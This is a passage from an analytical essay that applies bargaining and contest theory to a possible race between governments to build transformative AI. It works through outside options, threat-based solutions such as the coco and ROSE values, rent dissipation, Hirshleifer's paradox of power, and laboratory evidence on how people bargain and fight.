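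Real talks would probably mix these cases, and the mixture could change along the way, because each government decides month by month how hard to race. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the payoffs in each period without agreement depend on a game that the parties play in that period, and the bargaining can have multiple equilibria. The parties' fallbacks can also change during the talks. During a strike, for example, the firm trains replacement workers while the strikers find temporary jobs or run down their funds. In *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats*, which models short-run and long-run payoffs separately, such changes substantially alter the outcome, especially how long disputes last. An AI lead that grew or shrank during the talks would be a change of this kind, so an estimate of the leader's odds on the first day might not be enough to predict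 the split.

### When the leader is nearly certain to win

The outside option principle helps a trailing party, but much less against a leader who would almost certainly win a race at little cost. Let V be the value of racing to the leader, out of 100, and suppose the trailing party would get nothing from a race. If V is above 50 and the race is an outside option, the trailing party gets 100 − V, which is the upper limit R − C from the previous section. If V is instead the leader's disagreement payoff, the trailing party gets half as much.

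The difference between the two cases is 25 points when V is 50 and 5 points when V is 90. When V is 99, it is half a point, and the trailing party is arguing over whether it should have 1% of the future or 0.5%.

V is close to 100 only if the leader is nearly sure to win and racing would destroy little of the prize. If racing would destroy half the prize, V is 50 even for a leader who is certain to win, and the difference between a 50–50 and a 75–25 split remains. The trailing party loses this protection when both conditions hold. They may well hold together, since a leader far enough ahead has less need to spend heavily or cut corners.

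If racing costs nothing and both parties are risk-neutral, there is no surplus, so the distinction makes no difference at any odds.

### What bargainers do in the laboratory

These results assume that bargainers reason their way to the equilibrium. Experimenters have tested whether people treat the two kinds of fallback differently.

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the outside option principle, which holds that an option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would actually leave, against the common practice of using outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's solution. For a pie of 100 and an option of 30, the principle predicts a 50–50 split and the common practice predicts 65–35, as in the table above. The principle's prediction did well compared with the conventional one.

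Later evidence supported the theory less well. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the discount factor, the outside option, the probability that the game would end, and who moved first, in combination. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and players with one seemed to expect this. Even so, behaviour tended to differ more where the predictions differed more.

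Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, measured the size of the response directly. Their subjects bargained repeatedly, against changing opponents, over a known sum of money. In each round the experimenters drew new, unequal disagreement payoffs at random and told both sides what they were. In one version, a demand game, the two players stated their demands simultaneously and received their disagreement payoffs if the demands added up to more than the sum available. In the other, the bargaining was unstructured.

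For risk-neutral players, an extra 10 in one's own disagreement payoff should add 5 to one's share, and an extra 10 in the opponent's should subtract 5. Subjects' shares changed by only about half as much, or roughly 2.5. This was true in both versions and in early and late rounds, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Risk aversion could not explain the result either, but a simple model in which people care about the other player's payoff could.

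Navarro and Veszteg (2020) report that researchers still disagree about such results. Some think bargainers behave essentially as game theory predicts, while others think concern for the other side explains the data better. The results are also hard to apply to states. Anbarci and Feltovich found the same weak response with two sums of money, one four times the other, in their 2011 working paper. This suggests that small changes in the stakes matter little, but the stakes in a contest over most of the reachable universe would be far larger. Governments also answer to voters, generals and allies, who might care less about fairness to a rival than students do about fairness to a stranger, or might refuse a humiliating split that a student would accept.

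The experiments show that the theory's exact splits can fail even under favourable conditions, with fixed rules and payoffs that everyone knows. Two governments would have to guess their odds of winning, and each could dispute the other's guess, so they would be unlikely to settle on exactly 86–14. The direction of the effect, that a stronger fallback brings a larger share, seems much more likely to carry over to governments than its size.

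A preference for equal splits could help a trailing party, but only up to a point. In the pie of 100, the theory predicts that a disagreement payoff of 30 moves the split from 50–50 to 65–35, while a half-strength response moves it to about 57–43. The same response to a payoff of 70 would give the stronger party 67.5, which is less than it gets with no deal. In Anbarci and Feltovich's (2017) follow-up experiment, subjects earned their disagreement payoffs, and about a quarter of the time one player's payoff was more than half the total. Subjects still gained less from a strong position than the theory predicts. But a player whose disagreement payoff is more than half the total loses money by accepting an even split, and a leader for whom racing is worth 81 would lose 31 by accepting 50.

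## When parties choose their threats

A government can decide in advance how it will act if talks fail, and it can tell its rival. The disagreement payoffs then depend on these threats, not only on the race, as assumed so far. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory to situations of this kind. In his model, each party first commits to a threat, which is the action it will take if there is no deal. The payoffs that would result from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from that point as before.

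Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote Harsanyi and Selten's distinction between variable and fixed threats. Threats are variable if each player can choose among several ways of retaliating and commit to one. They are fixed if the situation alone determines what happens without a deal. The AI race probably involves both kinds. A country cannot simply choose its chance of winning, but it can partly choose how destructively it competes.

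### A game with two threats

Suppose a leader and a trailing party each choose between peace and a threat. They measure payoffs in something they can pay each other, such as money, and the most they can have between them is 100. If d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs and they split the surplus evenly, the leader gets:

d₁ + (100 − d₁ − d₂)/2 = 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

The leader's share therefore depends only on the gap between the two disagreement payoffs. The leader wants the gap to be as large as possible, and the trailing party wants it to be small or negative. The table shows the result of each combination of threats.

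| Who threatens | Leader's payoff without a deal | Trailing party's payoff without a deal | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50–50 |
| Only the leader | 40 | 10 | 65–35 |
| Only the trailing party | 30 | 30 | 50–50 |
| Both | 20 | 0 | 60–40 |

The leader does better by threatening, whatever its rival does. Given that, the trailing party should threaten too, because it then gets 40 instead of 35. When both threaten, the disagreement point is (20, 0), and the parties agree on a 60–40 split. They live in peace, the trailing party gives the leader 10, and neither carries out its threat.

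Both threats would hurt the party making them. The leader's threat works because a peaceful rival would lose 40 from it, while the leader would lose only 10. If the leader stayed peaceful, the trailing party's threat would make each side lose 20, so the trailing party would gain nothing by it. If the leader is also threatening, the trailing party's threat makes the leader lose 20 and the trailing party only 10, which is enough for the trailing party to win back 5.

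The same arithmetic applies to the earlier race, which was worth 81 to the leader and 9 to the trailing party. If the leader could commit to a more destructive race, worth 76 to itself and nothing to its rival, the split would move from 86–14 to 88–12. The leader would therefore gain by threatening a race that would leave it 5 worse off than the original one. A trailing party might threaten sabotage in reply, which a later section examines.

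### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai found a formula that gives the result of such a game directly. They call it the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. If A is the leader's payoff in each outcome and B the trailing party's, the leader's value is:

½ max(A + B) + ½ minmax(A − B)

The cooperative part, ½ max(A + B), is half of the largest total the parties could reach together. The competitive part comes from an imaginary contest in which the leader tries to maximize A − B and its rival tries to minimize it. The minmax value is the gap the leader can guarantee, however well its rival plays. The trailing party's value is the cooperative part minus the competitive part.

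In the game above, the largest total is 100, so the cooperative part is 50. The gap between the payoffs is 0 if neither party threatens, 30 if only the leader does, 0 if only the trailing party does and 20 if both do. The leader can guarantee a gap of 20, so the competitive part is 10. The value of the game is therefore 60 for the leader and 40 for the trailing party.

Kalai and Kalai show that, for two parties who can pay each other and know all the payoffs, the main theories of variable threats lead to this same answer, whether they start from Nash's solution, Kalai–Smorodinsky or equal gains. The choice among these solutions therefore doesn't matter here, although it made a large difference for two risk-averse powers. For games with more than two players, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give a formula that accounts for threats between groups of players, and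 prove it is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms.

In this theory, a threat can be a refusal to help as well as an attack. In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, a player can give up $1 to bring another player $3, or do nothing. Under the coco value, the first player makes the sacrifice and receives $2 in return, so each ends up $1 ahead. The first player's only threat is to do nothing, and that is enough to earn half the net gain.

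Kalai and Kalai offer the coco value mainly to an arbitrator looking for an efficient and fair result, not as a description of how people bargain. It is weak as a prediction because, in the game with two threats, each party would be better off choosing peace after failed talks, whatever the other did. The leader would gain 10 by dropping its threat, and the trailing party would gain 10 or 20. If neither could commit to a threat beforehand, both would expect peace, the disagreement point would be (50, 50), and the leader could not extract anything.

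In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) reach a similar solution for a game that repeats forever and where players can sign contracts. Enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off version. But a race that one side wins outright does not repeat, so something would still have to bind a government to its threats about how it would run the race.

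### Threats between rival value systems

The worked game involves two parties who want the same thing. Threats may be worse when the parties want different things, because one side can then produce something that it doesn't mind but the other finds terrible, perhaps using few resources. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill raise this problem in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, though they are otherwise hopeful about trade between moral views. For example, a group that wants a conventional utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

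Suppose that Bob cares deeply about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. MacAskill's summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds that groups might modify themselves or make binding commitments so that they would actually carry out such threats.

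If Bob gives in, nobody mistreats any animals, but he may lose most of what he had. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view would also lose resources to less scrupulous people, because they would be less willing to make threats themselves. The game above shows a small loss of this kind, since a trailing party that refuses on principle to threaten gets 35 instead of 40.

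Alice might instead carry out her threat. This never happens in Nash's model, where both sides know all the payoffs and believe each other's commitments. Real parties can misjudge whether a rival means what it says, or commit themselves before they learn that the rival has done the same. Even a few executed threats could matter a great deal on views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. If a galaxy full of suffering is a hundred times as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good, then using 1% of all galaxies to carry out threats would outweigh the good in the other 99%.

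How bad executed threats would be depends on the moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a mostly great future, even if some threats are carried out, on views where value has an upper limit, good and bad are counted together, and bad does not weigh much more heavily than good. They think such a future is unlikely on views that give bad things much more weight. If everyone could prevent such threats, they think compromise would fall well short only on views where value keeps rising in proportion to resources.

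They say they have not studied threats in depth, and that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about it can make threats more likely. They show that a small number of executed threats could do great harm, but they do not estimate how many there would be. They doubt that all sides would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.

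### Solutions that give threats less effect

The coco value rewards a party for becoming more dangerous. If the leader in the worked game found a way to make its threat lower the trailing party's payoff by another 20, the agreement would move from 60–40 to 70–30. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, looks for "kinder" fallback points that would weaken this incentive.

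One simple idea is to set each party's fallback to whatever it would do purely for its own benefit. In the worked game this is peace, and the split returns to 50–50. But a tiny change in a party's preferences can then cause a large jump in the result. A party that slightly prefers a harmless action to a very harmful one gets no bargaining advantage from the harm it could do, but if it comes to slightly prefer the harmful action, it gets the full advantage. Anyone who could acquire or fake a slight preference for harming others would therefore have a reason to do so.

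A more elaborate proposal, the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), avoids this jump. A coin toss decides who moves first. The first mover commits to an action and then pays the other party to respond in whatever way maximizes their combined payoff. The payment only has to leave the other party as well off as responding selfishly would. The second mover can then propose the best overall outcome, give the first mover the amount it was going to get, and keep the rest. Each party's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two possible orders.

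If the leader in the worked game moves first and chooses peace, the total can reach 100. The trailing party could get 50 by responding selfishly, leaving the leader 50. If the leader threatens instead, the total is at most 50 and the trailing party can still get 10, leaving the leader 40. The leader therefore prefers peace. The trailing party also prefers peace when it moves first, and the result is 50–50. A threat that takes the same amount from a rival whatever the rival does has no effect on the ROSE value, because it reduces the total by as much as it reduces the payment the rival needs.

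Threats that punish only some responses still work, though less well. Suppose the trailing party alone chooses between plan A, which gives it 80 and the leader 20, and plan B, which gives it 40 and the leader 60. Under both the coco and ROSE values, the trailing party gets 80. Now suppose the leader learns how to make plan A worthless to the trailing party, without changing plan B or the leader's own payoffs. The leader's share rises from 20 to 60 under the coco value and to 40 under the ROSE value. The ROSE value also sets a firmer limit on threats, since no threat can earn a party more than its best payoff in the original game unless a rival's payments help.

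The argument that the ROSE value is the only reasonable solution is strongest in the special case where one party can act and the other can only pay. If payments aren't possible, a game may have several ROSE solutions, and the parties would have to bargain over which one to use.

The ROSE value would do little to help a trailing party in the basic AI race. If racing is worth 81 to the leader and 9 to its rival, the leader could get between 81 and 91 from a deal. The ROSE solution is the midpoint, which gives the same 86–14 split as before. Because the leader would race for its own benefit, a rule that filters out threats made only for effect leaves its position unchanged.

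### How norms against threats can reduce arming

Diplomats often condemn threats while their governments continue to arm. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) argue that such statements may be useful even if hypocritical. Where countries cannot agree to enforceable limits on weapons, a shared habit of giving threats little weight makes weapons less useful in negotiations, so both sides buy fewer.

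In one model, two parties dispute a piece of land. Each also has its own land and a stock of labour, which it can use to make guns or consumer goods. The more guns a party has, the better its chance of winning a fight for the disputed land. Extra land becomes less useful the more a party has, so both prefer dividing the disputed land to fighting over all of it. They make their guns first, then divide the land by a rule both know in advance.

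Anbarci and colleagues compare two familiar rules, equal gains (which they call "split the surplus") and Kalai–Smorodinsky, with a third, equal sacrifice. Under equal sacrifice, both parties give up the same amount from their ideal payoffs, which are defined as in Kalai–Smorodinsky. A party's disagreement payoff then affects the result only by limiting what its rival could ideally get.

For two identical parties, arming is highest under equal gains, lower under Kalai–Smorodinsky and lowest under equal sacrifice. Each party gets half the disputed land under every rule, so both are best off under the rule with the fewest guns. Under equal gains, one party's guns shrink the surplus that both parties share but strengthen only that party's claim. Under equal sacrifice, a party's guns directly reduce its own ideal payoff and help it only by reducing its rival's ideal payoff.

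A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds gains from trade to the model. If the gains from trade are large enough, the equal-sacrifice rule or the equal-gains rule can support peace without arming, while Nash's solution always leads to some arming. If the gains from trade are small, every rule leads to some arming.

For a trailing party, the choice of rule could matter more than the savings on weapons. In the two-power model with logarithmic utility, if the leader has a 90% chance of winning, equal sacrifice, measured in utility, would give the trailing party 37.6% of the resources, compared with 11.5% under Nash's solution. If the leader has a 99% chance, the trailing party would get 8.1% instead of 1.5%. Both splits leave the leader better off than racing.

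But the leader would give up a great deal by accepting this rule, and the case for it is weakest when the parties are unequal. In numerical examples with unequal parties, Anbarci and colleagues found that equal sacrifice remained best for both until the differences were substantial, after which there was sometimes no rule that both preferred. The result also depends on diminishing returns. If both parties value resources in strict proportion to the amount and can divide them freely, all three rules give the same split, so a norm favouring one rule over the others cannot reduce arming.

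### Where the bargain should start

Philosophers and economists have also argued about whether a fair agreement should take threats into account. *The Limits of Liberty*, by the economist James Buchanan (1975), starts from what people could get by force. According to Econlib's review, Buchanan imagines people in anarchy who reach a "natural distribution", some assignment of rights and boundaries, before they negotiate. They then sign a "disarmament contract", in which everyone agrees to stop preying on everyone else, and go on to define their rights. Everyone gains by avoiding the violence and waste of anarchy.

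Buchanan's reason is practical. *The Limits of Liberty* argues that any proposal for reform has to begin "from where we are", not from an ideal world whose people have a different history. His approach also needs no prior theory of what people deserve, only their unanimous consent. In the AI case, the baseline would be the expected result of the race, and the leader in the earlier example would get 86.

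The philosopher David Gauthier rejected this baseline in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He excludes whatever a party gains by making others worse off than they would have been without that party. To explain why, he imagines masters who offer to stop coercing their slaves if the slaves will keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides would be better off without the coercion. But once the threat is gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier concludes that rational people will keep an agreement willingly only if it does not start from coercion.

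This is a serious objection to Buchanan, although it is weaker if the stronger party keeps its power after signing. The model of guns and land suggests another objection. If people know that the bargain will start from what each could get by force, they have a reason to build up their forces before it begins.

Gauthier's baseline has the opposite problem. If it excluded everything the leader could win by overpowering its rival, the split would be close to even, as it was when today's holdings set the terms. The leader has no reason to accept that unless it already believes gains from coercion should not count, which is the kind of moral constraint Gauthier hoped to derive from self-interest. Two evenly matched powers have a selfish reason to disregard threats, because they would spend less on weapons. But if racing is worth 81 to the leader, it would have to save at least 31 on weapons before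 an even split, worth 50, was worth accepting.

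## What racing costs and how effort becomes a chance of winning

The examples so far assumed a 90% chance of winning and a race that used up a tenth of the prize. Both numbers depend on how hard the parties race. A government that spends more on chips, power stations and researchers improves its odds, worsens its rival's, and has less left for everything else. Economists use contest models to work out each side's odds and the cost of the race together.

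### From effort to odds

A contest success function is a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the effort each puts in. The most common version depends on the ratio of the two efforts. If one side puts in x and the other y, the first side wins with probability:

p = x^m/(x^m + y^m)

The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how much a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, effort makes no difference and the contest is a coin toss. As m becomes very large, whoever puts in slightly more effort is almost sure to win.

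| Decisiveness (m) | Chance with 10% more effort than the rival | Chance with twice the rival's effort | Effort needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.2% | 58.6% | 81 times the rival's |
| 1 | 52.4% | 66.7% | 9 times |
| 2 | 54.8% | 80.0% | 3 times |
| 4 | 59.4% | 94.1% | 1.7 times |

A contest's decisiveness is separate from whether the winner takes everything. At m = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a side that contributes a third of the effort has a one-in-three chance of taking the whole prize. A race to transformative AI could therefore be winner-takes-all and still leave a trailing party with good odds.

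Another family of formulas uses the difference between the efforts. Efforts of 10 and 20 give the same odds as efforts of 110 and 120, whereas the ratio formula at m = 1 gives the weaker side 33% in the first case and 48% in the second. A side that makes no effort against a rival that makes some has no chance under the ratio formula but keeps some chance under the difference formula. The choice matters for AI because nobody knows whether a fixed lead in computing power counts for less as both sides grow. The calculations below use the ratio formula.

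### How much of the prize the racers use up

Rent dissipation is the part of a prize's value used up in competing for it. Suppose n equal racers compete for a prize worth V, and each unit of effort costs one unit of value. If every other racer puts in z, a racer that puts in x expects to gain:

V·x^m/(x^m + (n − 1)z^m) − x

The racer adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

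mV(n − 1)x^(m−1)z^m/(x^m + (n − 1)z^m)² = 1

Equal racers make equal efforts, so x = z. The condition simplifies to x = mV(n − 1)/n², and multiplying by n gives the total effort:

(n − 1)/n · mV

When m = 1, two racers each put in effort worth a quarter of the prize and have an even chance of winning it, so each expects a net gain of a quarter of the prize. Their combined effort is worth half the prize. With ten racers, the combined effort is worth 90% of the prize, and each racer expects a net gain of only 1% of it.

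The formula holds only while m is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two racers and about 1.1 for ten. Each racer wins V/n on average. Above the limit, the formula gives each racer an effort greater than V/n, so a racer would do better by staying out. At the limit, total effort equals the whole prize.

Rent dissipation counts all effort as waste, which is too pessimistic for research. In a survey of contest experiments, Sheremeta (2013) points out that society may want the extra spending in research and patent races because outsiders benefit from it. Companies racing to build transformative AI also sell useful products along the way. The figures above are therefore upper estimates of the loss to the world, though each racer still has to cover its own spending.

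Racers are rarely equal. Suppose that m = 1 and the leader wins more often because progress costs it less. Both sides then end up spending the same amount, p(1 − p)V, where p is the leader's chance. The leader's lower costs buy it more progress for the same money. For a 90% chance, its rival's costs per unit must be nine times as high. The disagreement payoffs are p²V for the leader and (1 − p)²V for the trailing party. With a prize of 100 they come to:

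| Leader's chance of winning | Each side spends | Leader's disagreement payoff | Trailing party's disagreement payoff | Agreement if they split the saving evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50–50 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 1 | 90–10 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 98.01 | 0.01 | 99–1 |

In the second row, the leader has the same fallback as in the earlier 86–14 example, where racing destroyed part of the prize. The trailing party's fallback is 1 instead of 9, because it spends 9 on a chance worth 10. Both sides lose 9 by racing, so the split again matches their odds of winning. A trailing party would therefore prefer a rival that fears damage to the prize more than the expense of the race.

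The table also shows that lopsided races use up less of the prize. Two equally matched rivals together use up half of it, but a leader with a 99% chance of winning and its rival together use up about 2%, because neither gains much by trying harder. A deal could therefore save the leader less as its lead grows.

### The paradox of power

In these calculations the prize has a fixed value, however much the racers spend trying to win it. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) studied struggles in which every unit of resources used for fighting leaves one less unit to fight over. He had complained in an earlier paper that studies of such competition usually leave out the other uses of the resources.

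Suppose one side holds 150 units of resources and the other 50. Each divides its units between production and fighting. What both sides produce goes into a common pool, so if they put F₁ and F₂ into fighting, the pool is 200 − F₁ − F₂. The contest success function determines each side's share of the pool.

At m = 1, each side puts 50 units into fighting, which is a third of the richer side's resources and all of the poorer side's. Their efforts are equal, so each gets half of the pool. The pool contains only the richer side's remaining 100 units, so each side ends with 50. The poorer side ends up equal to the richer side without producing anything, and the richer side loses two-thirds of what it started with. Fighting uses up half of all resources.

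To see why the richer side does not simply outspend its rival, suppose it raised its fighting effort from 50 to 60. Its share would rise from 50% to 54.5%, but the pool would shrink from 100 to 90, and it would end with 49 instead of 50. Both sides face this trade-off, because fighting costs each of them part of the same pool. Setting the gain from one more unit of fighting equal to its cost gives the same answer for both:

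F₁ = F₂ = 100m/(1 + m)

This applies as long as the poorer side can afford it. At m = 1 the amount is exactly 50, all that the poorer side has. At m = 4 it would be 80, so the poorer side runs out. It still puts all 50 units into fighting, and the richer side's best reply is about 69. The results for several values of m are:

| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side's fighting effort | Poorer side's fighting effort | Pool left to divide | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with |
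|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 50 | 85.6 | 53.4 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 69.2 | 50 | 80.8 | 63.5 | 17.3 |

At m = 4, the poorer side gets about 21% of the pool, less than the 25% of resources it started with. The richer side increases its share only when m exceeds about 3.4, and even then both sides end with far less than they had.

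This is the paradox of power, in which the poorer side often improves its position relative to the richer one. Hirshleifer explains that the poorer side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into the conflict, and that the richer side pulls ahead only when the conflict is decisive enough. He uses the paradox to explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor. At m = 1, the paradox can hold across a much wider gap in resources. A side with 20 units against 180 would put all 20 into fighting and end with about 43.

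The example assumes that one side's production is a perfect substitute for the other's. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) sets out the general model, in which the two sides' work can also be complementary. If they are complementary, the poorer side would have a reason to keep some resources in production, because the pool would be much smaller without its contribution.

If both sides know all this, they can bargain with the outcome of racing as their disagreement point. At m = 1, racing would leave each side with 50 out of an original total of 200, so splitting the saving evenly gives each 100, even though one side started with three times as much as the other. At m = 4, the same calculation gives the richer side 123 and the poorer side 77. A poor country that can credibly threaten to fight for everything may therefore get more from an agreement than its wealth would suggest.

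### Which case an AI race resembles

If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a small early lead could grow quickly, and the race would resemble the case of m = 4. People who expect this also tend to expect a decisive strategic advantage. But research involves luck, and rivals can copy ideas, hire away staff or steal designs. People who think these factors keep the race close expect a lower m, at which a country with a quarter of the resources is still a serious competitor. No such race has ended yet, so no one can estimate m from past results.

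Even with a low m, the paradox might not help a trailing party in an AI race. In Hirshleifer's example, a unit of fighting effort is as effective for the poorer side as for the richer. For a country that cannot buy advanced chips at any price, the fiftieth unit of effort may add very little. The poorer side in the example also gains by seizing a share of what the richer side produces today, whereas the main prize in the AI race lies in the future. That prize does not shrink unit for unit as the leader spends more on racing, so the leader has less reason to hold back than the richer side in the example.

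The 50–50 result mainly shows that a large advantage in resources need not bring an equally large advantage in the odds, and it isn't a forecast for the United States and China. The AI race seems closer to the decisive case if AI comes to automate most AI research, and otherwise closer to the raffle.

### A race in which the losers pay too

Economists have also modelled the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly, as an all-pay contest, meaning one in which losers do not get their investment back. In their model of two teams, a team that invests x₁ against a rival's x₂ succeeds with probability:

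a₁x₁/(b₁ + x₁ + x₂)

Here a₁ is the highest chance of success the team's technology allows, and b₁ measures how hard the research is. Because of b₁, a team can fail even without competitors, and there may be no winner. The prize is worth 1, each unit of investment costs c₁, and the teams want to maximise their chance of winning as long as they do not expect to lose money.

Each team can then be summed up in one number, its competition coefficient, a/c − b. The team with the highest coefficient invests that amount, and everyone else stays out. For example, let c be 1 and b be 0.2 for both teams, and let a be 0.9 for the first team and 0.8 for the second, so that their coefficients are 0.7 and 0.6. The second team would lose money by entering. The first invests 0.7 and wins with probability 0.7, so it spends the whole expected value of the prize and on average makes nothing, even though it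 is the only racer.

The result changes if the first team wants profit. With no rival it would invest only about 0.22, little enough for the second team to enter. In equilibrium the first team then invests 0.09 and has a 10% chance of winning, while the second invests 0.51 and has a 51% chance. The second team is the favourite despite its worse technology because it cares only about winning. A government that treats the race as a matter of national survival could overtake a more capable commercial rival in the same way.

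The model's conclusion is that few teams will ever compete seriously for AGI. This depends heavily on its assumptions, since several teams enter only if they have equal coefficients or different goals. Adding a second prize for a useful but not dominant system raises the coefficients and makes teams invest more, and the argument is that this would keep weaker teams out. In terms of rent dissipation, it would also make the race more expensive.

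A tax on the winner does the opposite. At a tax rate t, the coefficient falls to (1 − t)a/c − b. In the example, a tax of about 78% would stop even the stronger team from investing. The rate would be higher for a more dangerous AGI, because racers may cut corners on safety. But a tax needs a government with authority over the racers, and there is none when the racers are governments. A treaty that obliged the winner to share would have a similar effect if the racers trusted it. In the two-racer raffle with a prize of 100, guaranteeing the loser 20 would leave 80 for the winner. Only the difference of 60 would then be at stake, and total spending would fall from 50 to 30.

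### How people behave in laboratory contests

Experiments support the general pattern of these models better than their exact numbers. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the paradox of power in 24 experiments with 279 subjects. Some subjects faced the same partner throughout, and others faced a new one each round. The results supported the paradox. They also overwhelmingly favoured the self-interested equilibrium over the cooperative outcome, in which both sides would fight less and earn more.

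However, the subjects did drift somewhat towards cooperation. The drift was stronger between fixed partners and had grown by the sixteenth round, so the subjects may have been learning to trust each other. Two governments that deal with each other for decades are more like the fixed partners, at least until one of them expects to win outright.

*Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) added bargaining before the fight. In the main experiment, 288 subjects at a laboratory in Munich played 30 rounds with changing opponents. Each pair could divide 549 points peacefully or fight for them in a contest with m = 1. Effort cost one player less, which gave that player a predicted 56% chance of winning in some sessions and 78% in others. Everyone knew the costs, so theory predicts that nobody would fight.

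In half of the sessions, the experimenters proposed the Nash solution, and the players could only accept or reject it. In the other half, the two players stated their own demands at the same time and fought if these added up to more than the prize. Many pairs fought in every version:

| How the players bargained | Pairs that fought when the odds were nearly even | Pairs that fought when one side was much stronger |
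|---|---|---|
| The experimenters proposed a split | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| The players stated their own demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |

Inequality caused more fighting only when the players had to find a split themselves. An equal split was the obvious answer for nearly equal players, and 46% of their pairs agreed on one that was almost exactly equal. That answer no longer worked for unequal players, and fewer than 1% agreed on it. Showing them the Nash split as a non-binding suggestion barely helped, and 51.2% still fought.

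The weaker player was usually the one to reject a proposed split. When the gap in strength was large, weaker players turned down a split that gave them 122 points about a third of the time, although fighting was worth only about 27 points to them in theory. Herbst and colleagues suggest that people care about relative standing, since a fight gave the weaker player its only chance of finishing ahead. But when the experimenters offered two unequal players the 305–244 split meant for near equals, the stronger player rejected it 45.4% of the time.

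When unequal players agreed on their own demands, the stronger received 312 points on average and the weaker 178, compared with 427 and 122 under the Nash solution. When they fought, the stronger averaged 318.5 points and the weaker 2.7. The weaker side therefore captured the whole surplus from avoiding a fight, but only in the half of cases where talks succeeded. A trailing country could read this as encouragement to ask for more than its odds justify, or as a warning that such demands often end in a fight it will lose.

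Those who fought also spent between 13% and 48% more than the theory predicts. For nearly equal players, the predicted combined cost was about 271 points and the actual averages were 306 to 318. For unequal players, the prediction was 190 and the averages were 228 to 282. Other contest experiments have also found overspending, though not in every design. Sheremeta reports significant overspending in all-pay auctions, where the highest effort wins, but average efforts close to the prediction in tournaments that rank the contestants. A later review by Sheremeta finds that most predictions about what raises or lowers effort hold despite the overspending.

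Groups can lose much more in contests than individuals do. In *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, Abbink studied teams whose members could punish each other after seeing what each had contributed to the fight. Losses reached 869% of the equilibrium level. Governments and companies also consist of groups, and officials who argue for restraint may lose their careers. But Abbink warns in a survey of conflict experiments that laboratory results may not fully apply outside the artificial setting. If the tendency does carry over, a real race would waste more than the formulas imply, so a deal would save more.

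### Racing through space

Winning the race to transformative AI might only start another race, for resources beyond Earth. The economist Robin Hanson studied such a race in "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998). In his model, colonists settle a place with useful resources, build up for a while, and then launch "seeds" towards new places. They choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, and how fast and far to send them.

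Colonists may want different things, but those who reach new places first shape the frontier. If nothing travels faster than light, nobody behind them can easily catch up to enforce a rule. Hanson therefore argues that selection would eventually determine behaviour at the frontier, even if most colonists started out with other plans. Colonists who stopped to enjoy what they had found would fall behind those who used it to make more and faster seeds.

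Near the speed of light, going slightly faster takes much more energy. A probe at 99% of the speed of light arrives only 9% sooner than one at 90%, but it needs about 4.7 times as much energy to get up to speed, not counting the energy needed to slow down. A single owner of a galaxy would probably not think the earlier arrival worth the energy. Two rivals might, because whoever arrives second could get nothing. With many such rivals, the contest formula at m = 1 implies that together they use up resources worth nearly as much as the prize.

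Hanson's argument is weaker if one power controls every launch, or if rivals agree on boundaries and can defend them. A sole winner of the AI race could avoid the waste because it would have no competitors. Two powers that shared the long-term resources would need to agree on who may go where, as well as how much each receives. Otherwise, they could lose much of what they saved by not racing on Earth to a race through space.

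### Why expecting a deal can encourage racing

Two powers that expect to reach an agreement still each have a reason to race first if its terms will reflect their odds of winning. The parties in the model of guns and land likewise armed before they divided the land.

Suppose two equal powers know that next year they will divide 100 units according to their odds of winning at that time, and that m = 1. A power that spends x while its rival spends y will receive 100x/(x + y) units and will have spent x. This is the same as its expected result from the race itself, so each power spends 25, they agree to split the prize 50–50, and each gains 25 net. The deal spares them the risk of defeat and any later losses, but together they have already spent half the prize preparing for it.

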